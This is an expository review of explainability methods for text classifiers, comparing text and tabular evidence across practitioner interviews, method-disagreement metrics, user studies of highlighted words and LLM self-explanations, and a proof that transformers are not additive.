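The claim that findings from general machine learning do not transfer directly to text was a reason for the interviews, which could not test it. The interviewers asked people about their experience, their reasons for wanting explanations, their methods and their difficulties, but did not ask them to compare text with tables.

To support the idea that text poses special problems, the paper cites an experiment by some of the same researchers. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribution methods explain a model's outputs equally well for men and women. They applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, to five transformers. Some inputs were pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". They scored the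 explanations on seven measures of faithfulness, simplicity and stability.

Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and repeated run, 72 per cent showed a statistically significant difference between the sexes. In 55 per cent, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation. Differences remained common when the researchers trained two models from scratch on only the balanced sentence pairs, so biased training data cannot be the whole cause.

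But every model in the experiment read text. One of the datasets did begin as a table. It came from COMPAS, commercial software that US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers turned each row into a string such as "3 priors, score factor 1, under 45", and they did not run the methods on the original columns. (The men and women in these records also differ in ways other than sex, so this part of the experiment is weaker evidence of gender bias than the sentence pairs.)

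The contrast between text and tables comes from the paper's discussion of earlier work. In a table, sex is one column, which a researcher can change without altering anything else. In a text, it may appear in a pronoun, in a noun such as "sister" or "actress", or only through context. This makes bias harder to test for in text, but it does not show that the methods perform worse there. The three earlier studies of such disparities all used tables, and the experiment extended that work to text.

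### The same complaints from people who work on other data

Interviews with people who mostly work with other kinds of data are a better check on the claim. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. The practitioners worked on cars, insurance, property, demand forecasting, face recognition and audio, among other things. Three listed NLP as an area of expertise, so this is not a pure comparison group. Still, if text were the main source of the difficulties, the two sets of interviews should be quite different.

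The table lists the ten challenges from the text interviews, with the nearest match from the general ones.

| Challenge in the text interviews | Match in the general interviews (people out of 14) |
|---|---|
| No agreed terms, standards or guidelines | No standard approach (7) |
| Clients and colleagues cannot follow an explanation that experts find clear | Communicating with non-technical people (10) |
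| Unclear legal requirements, such as those of the AI Act | Safety and compliance (2) |
| High demands on computing power and memory | Limited resources (3) |
| Explanations too slow for live use | Limited resources (3) |
| LLMs too large for the usual methods | Partial: understanding opaque models (6) |
| Models that are easier to explain perform worse | Balancing explainability with other qualities (5) |
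| No accepted way to evaluate explanations | None |
| Poorly maintained software | Partial: no ready-made tools, mentioned under "no standard approach" |
| Languages other than English, and subjects outside the expert's own field | None |

Six of the ten challenges have a clear match in these interviews, and two have a partial one. Evaluation has no match, but it is a problem for tables too. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares ways of measuring faithfulness on tabular problems and finds that they disagree. Half of the last challenge also applies beyond text, since an engineer who cannot interpret an explanation of a medical text would probably have the same trouble with a table of laboratory results. Only the difficulty with languages other than English is clearly specific to text. The difficulty with LLMs comes from the kind and size of the model, so it would arise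 even if the input were a table row.

These matches count against the claim, at least as it applies to practitioners' problems. Dhaini and colleagues note that their finding about the popularity of SHAP and LIME agrees with that of Habiba and colleagues, so this general finding did carry over. The matches can't show whether the methods work equally well on both kinds of data. The general interviews did not include a comparable question about satisfaction, so we can't tell whether 11 dissatisfied people out of 15 is unusually high.

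Another set of interviews points to causes other than text. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) reports interviews with 42 practitioners about general machine-learning projects. Only one reported using explanation methods in a live product to increase trust. Several distrusted the methods because the explanations did not always make sense. One had noticed that explanations seemed to get worse as a model used more features, and another that they got worse as a model had more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These are two people's impressions, but neither person mentioned text as the reason.

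### How to measure disagreement

Researchers can test such impressions by comparing several methods on the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all thought raw scores from different methods couldn't be compared. They instead compared the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One had seen two explanations disagree on whether bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

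The researchers turned these habits into measures. Two of them compare the k highest-ranked features from each method, ignoring plus and minus signs when ranking:

- Feature agreement = (number of features that appear in both lists) / k
- Rank agreement = (number of features that appear in the same position in both lists) / k

For the linear credit score from the earlier sections, for example, the plain gradient for each column is the column's weight. But integrated gradients, with the average applicant as the baseline, gives the same values as SHAP.

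| Position | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past defaults (−40) | Past defaults (−60) |
| 2 | Years in job (+5) | Income (−20) |
| 3 | Income (+2) | Years in job (+10) |

The top two features in each list have only past defaults in common, and it is in the same position in both, so feature agreement and rank agreement are both 1/2. For all three features, feature agreement has to be 1, but rank agreement falls to 1/3. Sign agreement, the fraction of features that appear in both lists with the same sign, is 2/3 because income is positive in one list and negative in the other.

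Neither method has made a mistake. The +2 means that more income would raise the applicant's score, and the −20 means that her income is below average. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two such explanations is correct, because the methods answer different questions. The weight also depends on the units, so if the lender recorded income in single dollars, the weight would shrink from 2 to 0.002 while the −20 stayed the same.

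All this happens with three columns and the simplest possible model. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) used simulated tables, where the researchers knew how the data was generated, and found situations where some methods fail. It also examined how the baseline and the way the data is prepared affect the results.

### Seven columns, twenty columns and a news sentence

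Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on real data, including two tables and one collection of texts. The COMPAS table has 7 columns on each defendant. German Credit has 20 columns on each of 1,000 loan applicants. In AG News, a model sorts sentences from news articles into four topics. For the news, they compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence, so the sentences averaged about 44 words.

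On the news sentences, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so the two methods' lists typically had at most one of the 11 words in the same position. The researchers found more disagreement on these sentences than on the tables, and more on German Credit than on COMPAS. They suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features.

Some of that growth would occur even if two methods ranked n features at random. The two lists would have a 1/n chance of placing the same feature at any given position, so the expected rank agreement would be 1/n. The expected feature agreement would be k/n, which increases with k.

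| | COMPAS | German Credit | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 7 columns | 20 columns | about 44 words |
| Models | Logistic regression, neural network, two kinds of tree model | The same four | LSTM |
| Rank agreement by chance | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Feature agreement by chance | 0.71 (top 5) | 0.25 (top 5) | 0.25 (top 11) |

A rank agreement of 0.1 is therefore worse than guessing on COMPAS but more than four times as good as guessing on AG News. Feature agreement on COMPAS also cannot fall below 0.6, because any two sets of five columns out of seven share at least three. Comparing raw scores for a short table and a long sentence will make the sentence look worse even if the methods work equally well on both.

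Rank agreement is also a strict measure for long lists. If one method puts an extra word at the top of an otherwise identical list, every other word moves down one place, and rank agreement is zero even though the lists share 10 of their 11 words. On AG News, feature agreement reached 0.61 for one pair of closely related methods, so low rank agreement does not mean the methods picked entirely different words.

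Rank correlation avoids some of these problems because it compares two complete orderings and averages zero for unrelated ones, whatever their length. On the news sentences, LIME's correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6. The correlation for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates the values by sampling, was between 0.2 and 0.4. On COMPAS, with a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for some defendants, meaning that the two orderings partly reversed each other. These results weaken the impression that disagreement is mild on tables and severe on text, but they don't prove that it was worse on tables, because individual correlations vary widely by chance when there are only seven features.

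The researchers changed the model as well as the data. The news classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, and none of the four models for the tables was an LSTM. On both tables, the methods disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about logistic regression, even though the columns and the people were the same. The researchers suggest that complicated models are harder to approximate, so the methods go wrong in different ways. If so, some of the disagreement on AG News may come from the LSTM.

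Sampling differed as well. KernelSHAP could try all 128 combinations of the seven columns in COMPAS, but it tried only 500 of the more than 17 trillion combinations for a 44-word sentence. The researchers found that a larger sample barely changed the scores, so the difference in sampling probably explains only a small part of the gap.

Their results on photographs suggest that explanation methods agree more when they score larger units. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the picture, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. The two pairs differed in method as well as unit size, so unit size may not explain the gap. It is still worth testing whether methods agree more about a loan applicant's letter when they score whole sentences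 instead of words.

To find out what text itself contributes, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. They could train a logistic regression on the counts of 20 chosen words, which would match German Credit in the number of inputs and the kind of model. Any remaining difference in how often explanation methods agree would then be better evidence about the data. Researchers could also have used the COMPAS strings in the gender-bias experiment, giving a transformer the facts as text and a second model the same facts as columns. This would have kept the information constant, but the models would still have differed.

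### Choosing between explanations that disagree

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the neural network trained on COMPAS. For each pair of methods, the researchers chose the defendant for whom the two rankings were most alike. Even so, participants judged in 68 per cent of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

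When participants saw a disagreement involving KernelSHAP, they chose it 67 per cent of the time. About a third of the reasons people gave for their choices concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another third concerned how well the explanation fitted their intuition, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. In 23 per cent of cases, the reason was that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, which is odd because the text specialists who were interviewed mostly used the same two methods.

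Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method or one with good documentation. Five had no way to decide, and only two would measure faithfulness. Most of the participants who described their work used tables, so this confusion is not specific to text either. It matters to refused applicants because a lender that runs several methods can choose the one that gives the reasons it prefers. Fixing the method and the baseline in advance would prevent that for both tables and text.

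### What medicine and finance ask for

Differences between professions may affect the choice of method as much as differences between data types. The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues compares explanations of language software in seven fields: medicine, finance, systematic reviews of research, customer relations, chatbots, social science and human resources. Medicine and finance are relevant here, but the survey does not cover law.

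| | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Main need | Explanations that clinicians can act on, and patient safety | Compliance with regulation, and fraud detection |
| Usual methods | Feature scores, extracted rules, displays of attention | SHAP, LIME, displays of attention, combined models |
| Particular difficulties | Privacy law, changes in patient records over time, fitting into clinical work | People who exploit explanations, the need for speed, changing markets |

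According to the survey, clinicians need explanations that correspond to medical concepts, while financial regulators want an audit trail. A list of highlighted words could be enough for an audit but of little use to a doctor, who thinks in terms of symptoms and diagnoses. Financial data also changes faster than medical data, and medical uses require stricter validation.

The survey is more useful for identifying needs than for showing that the methods meet them. Many of the measures it lists for each field, such as accuracy, evaluate the model's predictions, not its explanations. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the figures they collected are of this type. They also find that medicine has no standard way to establish whether an explanation is clinically valid.

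Practitioners in the general interviews also raised the problem of people exploiting explanations. Nine of the 14 interviewed by Habiba and colleagues saw a conflict between explaining a system and keeping it secure or private. One gave the example of car insurance, where telling a customer why a claim looks fraudulent may teach fraudsters how to write claims that avoid detection. Explanations are probably easier to exploit when the input is text. An applicant who learns that a sentence counted against her can reword it without changing any facts, whereas she could change a "past defaults" column in a table only by lying.

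## What readers learn from explanations of text and of tables

When explanation methods disagree, researchers can compare them by how much they help the reader. A common test is simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's output on new inputs. Someone who understands why a lender's model refused one applicant should be able to predict at least some of its decisions about others.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran this test on both text and a table. The text consisted of sentences from film reviews, which a neural network classified as positive or negative. The table held census records, and another neural network predicted from each row whether the person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Thirty-two undergraduates, who had all taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 predictions of what the models would do. The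 experiment compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME showed five words or columns with their scores.
- Anchor gave a short rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same output very likely.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits ending in the opposite output.
- Prototype showed the stored example that the input most resembled. This method is itself a neural network that classifies by similarity, so students who used it were predicting a different model.
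- Composite combined the other four.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted the output for 16 or 32 new inputs without the examples in view. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again for the same new inputs. In the counterfactual test, the student saw an input, the model's output and a slightly altered copy of the input, and predicted the output for the copy. A second round repeated the questions with explanations of the original inputs. In both tests, the change in accuracy between rounds measures how much the explanations helped.

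Hase and Bansal designed the tests so that students could not easily score well without understanding the model:

1. In the forward test, the explained examples are different from the test inputs. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so an explanation of a test input would give away the answer.
2. Students see the same examples without explanations first, which shows how much they can learn from the examples alone.
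3. The model is wrong on half of the inputs, so a student who simply gives the true label scores only 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, half of the altered copies keep the original output.
4. Students must answer every question. Otherwise a method that produces very narrow rules could look accurate, because students would answer only the few questions that the rules cover.

No group went through both rounds without explanations, though, so practice may account for part of any gain.

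### Does LIME work better on tables?

Before the students saw any explanations, their accuracy averaged 62.67 per cent on film reviews and 70.74 per cent on census records. The table shows how much their accuracy changed afterwards, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Method | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 |
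| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 |

Only LIME on census records shows a statistically significant gain (p = .014, compared with .834 for LIME on film reviews), but the study does not establish that LIME works better on tables than on text. The gain is 11.25 points on census records and 0.99 on film reviews, a difference of 10.26 points. If the two estimates are independent, the margin of error on the difference is √(8.83² + 9.58²), or about 13 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points in favour of text to 23 in favour of tables.

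Even the gain on tables is less certain than its p-value suggests, because Hase and Bansal tested ten combinations of method and data. If no explanation had any effect, there would still be roughly a 13 per cent chance of at least one p-value of .014 or lower. Each combination also had very few students, in some cases perhaps only three who completed the test. Hase and Bansal themselves advise caution because the intervals are wide.

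The two halves of the experiment differed in more than the kind of data. Students started from different levels of accuracy, judged different subject matter and predicted the outputs of different models. The film-review model was an LSTM, like the news classifier in the previous section, while the census model was a simpler network. To make the altered copies, the researchers changed one to three columns of a census record, or swapped up to about five words of a review for similar ones. The word swaps often produced nonsense.

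One of these nonsense reviews shows how LIME can fail to help a reader predict the model's output. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered copy read "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the output switched to negative. LIME had given each of the five words in its explanation a score smaller than 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so a reader would expect the output to stay positive. Anchor's rule had named only "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the copy. After seeing the explanations, students gave the right answer in 7 of 13 responses, about what they would get by guessing.

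LIME might still plausibly help more with tables, because the same columns recur in every row. A student who learns that education raises the predicted income can use that for the next person, whereas a word in a text, such as "bittersweet", may never come up again. This should matter most in the forward test, where students apply what they learned to new inputs. But Hase and Bansal report results by data type and by test, not for each combination of the two, so we can't tell whether LIME's gain on tables came from the forward test.

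### Liking an explanation and learning from it

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. They generally rated explanations of the table higher. LIME scored 5.36 on the table and 4.78 on text, and only Prototype scored higher on text.

These ratings did not predict whether a student would answer correctly. On text, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for the table was almost identical, so a modest relationship is still possible. But Composite got some of the highest ratings on both kinds of data without clearly improving accuracy on either. A bank that surveys customers about its explanations may therefore find out which ones they like without learning much about whether they understand them.

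### How people misread highlighted words

Explanations of text often highlight words, with darker colours for higher scores. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read such highlights correctly. They showed 50 paid online workers 150 sentences from English reviews, with the words shaded in red. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the shades at random, so a word's shade was the only guide to its importance.

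The shade did have by far the largest influence on the ratings, so participants broadly understood the display. But several things that should not have mattered also had statistically significant effects:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues think the rise occurs because a longer word has a larger coloured area.
- **Sentence length.** Participants rated words lower in longer sentences.
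- **Repeated exposure.** Ratings crept upwards over the course of the experiment and were still rising after 150 sentences.

These effects are much smaller than the effect of shade. The test statistic was 729 for shade, 4.2 for word length, 2.1 for repeated exposure and 1.8 for sentence length. Such statistics measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of an effect, but the fitted curves also show that shade has a much larger effect than the other factors. A reader is therefore unlikely to think a pale word is crucial just because it is long.

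Readers' own opinions about which words matter may be a more serious problem. Participants gave higher ratings to words with strongly positive or negative meanings, regardless of how the words were shaded. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. Judging words by their meaning is reasonable for assessing a review but not a model. An engineer who dismissed odd highlights in this way would have missed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting".

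A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and repeated exposure. In a third, Schuff and colleagues showed 60 people real integrated gradients scores for English reviews and tried two remedies. The first adjusted each shade to cancel the misreading their statistical model predicted. The second left the text uncoloured and showed each word's score as a bar.

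The bars removed the effect of word length, and the adjusted shades removed the upward drift in ratings but distorted the influence of word length in a new way. The evidence for the adjusted shades is also weaker, because the drift was not statistically significant in this study even with ordinary shading. Neither remedy fixed most of the other effects. Participants still judged a word's score by its rank within the sentence, which Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to prevent.

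*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with sentences from Wikipedia. Sixty-four crowdworkers saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores. Word length and repeated exposure again influenced the ratings, but sentence length did not.

Jacovi and colleagues' new finding was that a word's neighbours affect how important it seems. With random scores, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A dark neighbour from outside the phrase tended to make a word seem less important. With SHAP scores, the clear effect came from the word on the right within a phrase, which could make its neighbour seem more or less important. They have good evidence that neighbours matter but no rule for correcting the effect, and they question whether explanations of text should keep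 giving each word a score.

### The same effects in a chart of columns

Participants in these studies saw only text, so the following are predictions about which effects would carry over if a lender showed a loan officer a bar chart with one bar for each named column.

| Effect on text | In a bar chart of named columns |
|---|---|
| Word length | Unlikely, since bars removed it even for text |
| Sentence length | Possible if the number of bars varies, but a lender can keep it constant |
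| Repeated exposure | Likely for an officer who sees many charts, but not for an applicant who sees one |
| Prior opinions | Likely, since "past defaults" sounds important whatever its score |
| Rank among the other scores | Likely, since bars did not remove it |
| Neighbouring words | Possible for related columns, such as the highest and lowest credit score, but the lender can reorder them |

Most of these effects come from the display or the reader, so they only weakly support the claim that findings from tables do not carry over to text. A lender could reproduce the effect of word length in a table by colouring the cells instead of drawing bars. The effect of neighbours depends most on language, because "New" has to stand next to "York", whereas the order of columns is arbitrary.

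### Later tests on text

Later experiments with text had mixed results. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), people performed worse with highlights made by other people than with no explanation, and worse still with machine-made highlights. The texts had at most 175 words, and the researchers think highlights might be more useful for navigating longer documents. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) evaluated LIME and SHAP with a forward simulation test, among other measures. Their results led them to question whether scores for individual features suit such complex tasks.

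People can learn from explanations of text, and two other studies found that they did. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts, and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) explained outputs through broader concepts instead of single words, which made people better at predicting a model's outputs for beer reviews and news.

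Many readers want reasons in words. In an experiment on fake reviews reported in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), the vast majority of participants judged highlighting negatively, although a few liked it for quick reading. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". An LLM can easily write such a note, but readers may learn less from it than they think.

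Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers, and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions of the questions. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. That is around 15 more correct answers out of 700, and could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations misled them. In one, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

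Readers can also misunderstand how the steps of a model's written reasoning depend on one another. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked people which of four earlier steps would change a later step if it were missing. Their answers often did not match the correct one, which the researchers knew from the model's behaviour.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Professionals usually have to make good decisions, not predict what a model will do. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combined the results of nine articles on text, tables and images. Adding explanations to a model's advice improved decisions by 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so there may be no benefit. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task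 performance*, included 27 articles and found a gain of 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

On this measure, tables have no obvious advantage. Schemmer and colleagues found that people with a model's help did better on text than on tables. That could be because the advice was more useful for text, since most of the comparisons were with people who had no help. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with tables of defendants and census records, in which a model's predictions helped people but explanations added nothing. Haag excluded experiments in which people had to predict the model's output, such as Hase and Bansal's. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because someone may learn how a model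 behaves without learning when to overrule it.

Few of these results come from people who would use such explanations at work. Hase and Bansal tested students, Schuff et al. and Jacovi et al. tested laypeople, and Hong and Roth relied on volunteers. None of the four specifically recruited doctors, lawyers or loan officers. Professionals might do better, because they can recognise a reason that makes no sense in their field, or worse, because they have firmer opinions about what should matter and could read those into the explanation.

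### Language models in place of readers

User studies are expensive, so some researchers give the explanations to an LLM instead and measure how well it predicts the explained model's behavior. Mayne and colleagues tested self-explanations this way, using a panel of LLMs. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that an LLM can do well on such tests while largely ignoring the explanations.

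They used text classifiers that sorted, for example, biographies by occupation and film reviews by sentiment. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifiers were wrong on half of the test inputs, so an LLM that always gave the true label would score 0.5 at predicting their outputs. Yet an LLM given only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To do that, it had to match at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were difficult for both. Adding explanations changed few of its predictions. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method described dentists with words such as "teeth" and another with words such as "Professor", but the LLM's average score was 0.712 with both.

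Researchers can hide the class names, so that the LLM has to predict "Class_0" instead of "surgeon". Poché and colleagues then tried an explanation that revealed which class was which but nothing about how the classifier worked. It beat every real method. They recommend including such an explanation in every test as a check, and testing more of the classifier's mistakes.

The LLMs tested had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so larger ones may behave differently. One of the four did not show the small gains from explanations that the others did. All the tests used text, but an LLM could take the same shortcut with a table, because a column called "past defaults" allows a good guess without any explanation.

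Testing explanations on LLMs instead of people can also overstate how useful they are to people. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker LLM by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 for the volunteers. (The LLMs could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often.) The LLMs' yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60 per cent of the time. Mayne and colleagues' results are good evidence that self-explanations contain information about the model, but a doctor or loan officer may be able to use much less of that information than an LLM can.

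## Why one score per word cannot describe a transformer

Many of the explanations in those experiments gave each word a single score. Readers naturally add such scores up, so if "good" scores +1, they expect "good good" to count for +2. A model that works this way is called additive. The lender's scorecard and linear bag-of-words classifiers are both additive. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, a transformer cannot be additive. If those assumptions hold for the models people use, the proof is a strong reason to doubt word scores for text.

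### The theorem and its proof

Attention in a transformer computes a value vector from each token's vector, then takes a weighted average of the value vectors, with weights that sum to one. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector, just as the average of 7 and 7 is 7. A one-layer transformer without information about word positions therefore gives the same output for "good" and "good good", whereas an additive model adds the word's score twice for the second text.

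For a text with tokens t(1) to t(n), an additive model has the output

F = b + w₁(t(1)) + w₂(t(2)) + … + wₙ(t(n))

Here F is the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one class's probability to the other's, and b is a fixed starting amount. A token's weight may depend on its position. Leemann and colleagues consider texts of every length up to some maximum of at least two tokens, and assume that at least one token has a non-zero weight at some position after the first. Their proposition is that no parameter setting of a one-layer transformer then matches the additive model on all these texts.

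The proof uses texts that consist of k copies of one token:

1. Without position information, every copy starts as the same vector and has the same value vector v.
2. Attention computes a raw score for each copy. The scores are all equal, so each copy receives a weight of 1/k.
3. The weighted average is k × (1/k) × v = v, whatever k is.
4. The rest of the layer computes the output from this average and from the starting vector of one token. Neither depends on k, so the output doesn't either.
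5. The additive model's output changes when the text gains a copy at a position where the token's weight is not zero. The two models therefore disagree on at least one text.

The argument rules out every additive model except those with a constant output and those that depend only on the first token. It still holds with several attention mechanisms side by side, because the output of each is the same for any number of copies. It also holds with more layers. After the first layer, the copies still have identical vectors, which are the same for every k, so the same reasoning applies to the next layer. The argument covers GPT-style models too, which average over fewer tokens, because the average of identical vectors is the same vector however many there are.

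A single mismatch, such as one on the input "good good good good", refutes exact equality. But loan applications don't contain text like that, and the proof doesn't establish how large the mismatch is for ordinary sentences.

### Position information

Real transformers add position information to each token's vector, so the second "good" has a different vector from the first. Leemann and colleagues accept that such a model could in theory distinguish the two texts, but argue that it would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and that there are far too many texts for a network of realistic size. This argument is much weaker than the proof. If attention weights all tokens equally, the network can recover the sum by multiplying the average by the number of tokens, so it needs that number but not a separate correction for each text.

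BERT also places a special token before every text. Leemann and colleagues treat it as an ordinary token, but its presence means the input is no longer the pure repetition that the proof relies on. If all raw attention scores are equal, "good" receives half of the attention when it occurs once after the special token and two thirds when it occurs twice, so the output can change with the number of copies.

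Leemann and colleagues tested whether transformers learn additive models in practice. They invented a language of ten words with weights from −1.5 ("worst") to +1.5 ("perfect") and generated random texts of about 15 words, whose true log odds were the sum of the weights. They trained versions of BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) and GPT-2, all with position information, on these texts. They then tested the models on "perfect" repeated an increasing number of times. Each repetition raises the true log odds by 1.5. The outputs of ordinary neural networks without attention roughly followed this rise, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, even with 12 layers.

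These test texts were very unlike the training texts, in which only one word in 20 was "perfect". In a second test, Leemann and colleagues used new random texts like the training texts and fitted a linear model to each transformer's outputs. The linear models had mean squared errors between 0.20 and 0.51, while the weights and word frequencies imply that the true log odds have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs varied nearly as much, the linear models reproduced most of that variation. So the trained transformers were not additive, but they may have been close to additive on ordinary texts.

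### SLALOM: a value and an importance for each word

Leemann and colleagues propose to replace the single score with two. In their Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM), each token has a value v, which is the output if the token stands alone, and an importance s, which determines how much it counts beside other tokens. The output is a weighted average of the values:

F = Σ α(i) v(i), where α(i) = e^s(i) / Σ e^s(j)

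The formula for α is the softmax, which transformers also use to compute attention weights. Adding the same amount to every importance does not change α, so SLALOM fixes the sum of the importances.

In a hypothetical classifier that looks for pneumonia in medical notes, the word "pneumonia" has value +3 and importance 0, and "no" has value −1 and importance 2.

| Word | Value | Importance | e^importance | Share | Share × value |
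|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | −1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 | −0.88 |
| pneumonia | +3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 | +0.36 |

The output for "no pneumonia" is about −0.52, which counts against pneumonia. Adding the two values would give +2, the opposite conclusion.

A four-layer BERT model trained on the ten-word language behaved much like this. The additive column below shows the best result that position-dependent weights can give once they match the first four rows.

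| Text | BERT's log odds | Additive model | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.05 |

To match "perfect perfect", the additive model has to give a second "perfect" no weight at all, and it then fails on "worst perfect".

Leemann and colleagues also tested SLALOM on models that classify film and restaurant reviews. They removed up to ten random tokens from a review and used each explanation to predict how the output would change. The version of SLALOM designed for this task had up to 70 per cent less squared error than the next best method. Some of this advantage may come from fitting SLALOM to copies of the review with at most five tokens removed, which resembled the test, whereas LIME normally removes far more.

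The second score did not make it easier to find the most important words. In another test, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how far the output fell. Higher numbers are better, and each is an average over three models. The times are for explaining one text with 5,000 altered copies.

| Method | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 | 11.6 |
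| SLALOM, accurate version | 0.866 | 0.687 | 3.8 |
| SLALOM, fast version | 0.852 | 0.801 | 2.0 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 | 3.9 |

SLALOM has a more basic limit because it takes a weighted average of word values. That average always lies between the lowest and highest value, so two words that each count against an applicant can never count for her together. In the earlier loan letter example, neither "not" nor "missed" alone raised the probability of "good risk", but together they did. SLALOM cannot reproduce that with any choice of values and importances. It also ignores word order, and Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

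### What removing a word means

All these methods compare a text with versions that lack some of its words. With a table, a lender can fill in a missing income with the incomes of people in similar jobs. But a text with a deleted word may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's output may change for that reason alone. Hase and Bansal thought it was easier to omit a feature from text than from a table, but both later worked on this problem.

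*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that gives the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a blank token lowers this to 0.890, so the comma seems to matter. The paper's method instead uses BERT to predict possible replacements, runs the classifier on each, and averages the outputs, weighted by the probability BERT assigns to each replacement. "A" in place of the comma gives 0.977. "Not" gives 0.457, but BERT assigns it a very low probability, so it hardly affects the average. Across 500 explanations, words that people had labelled neutral received an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with blanking.

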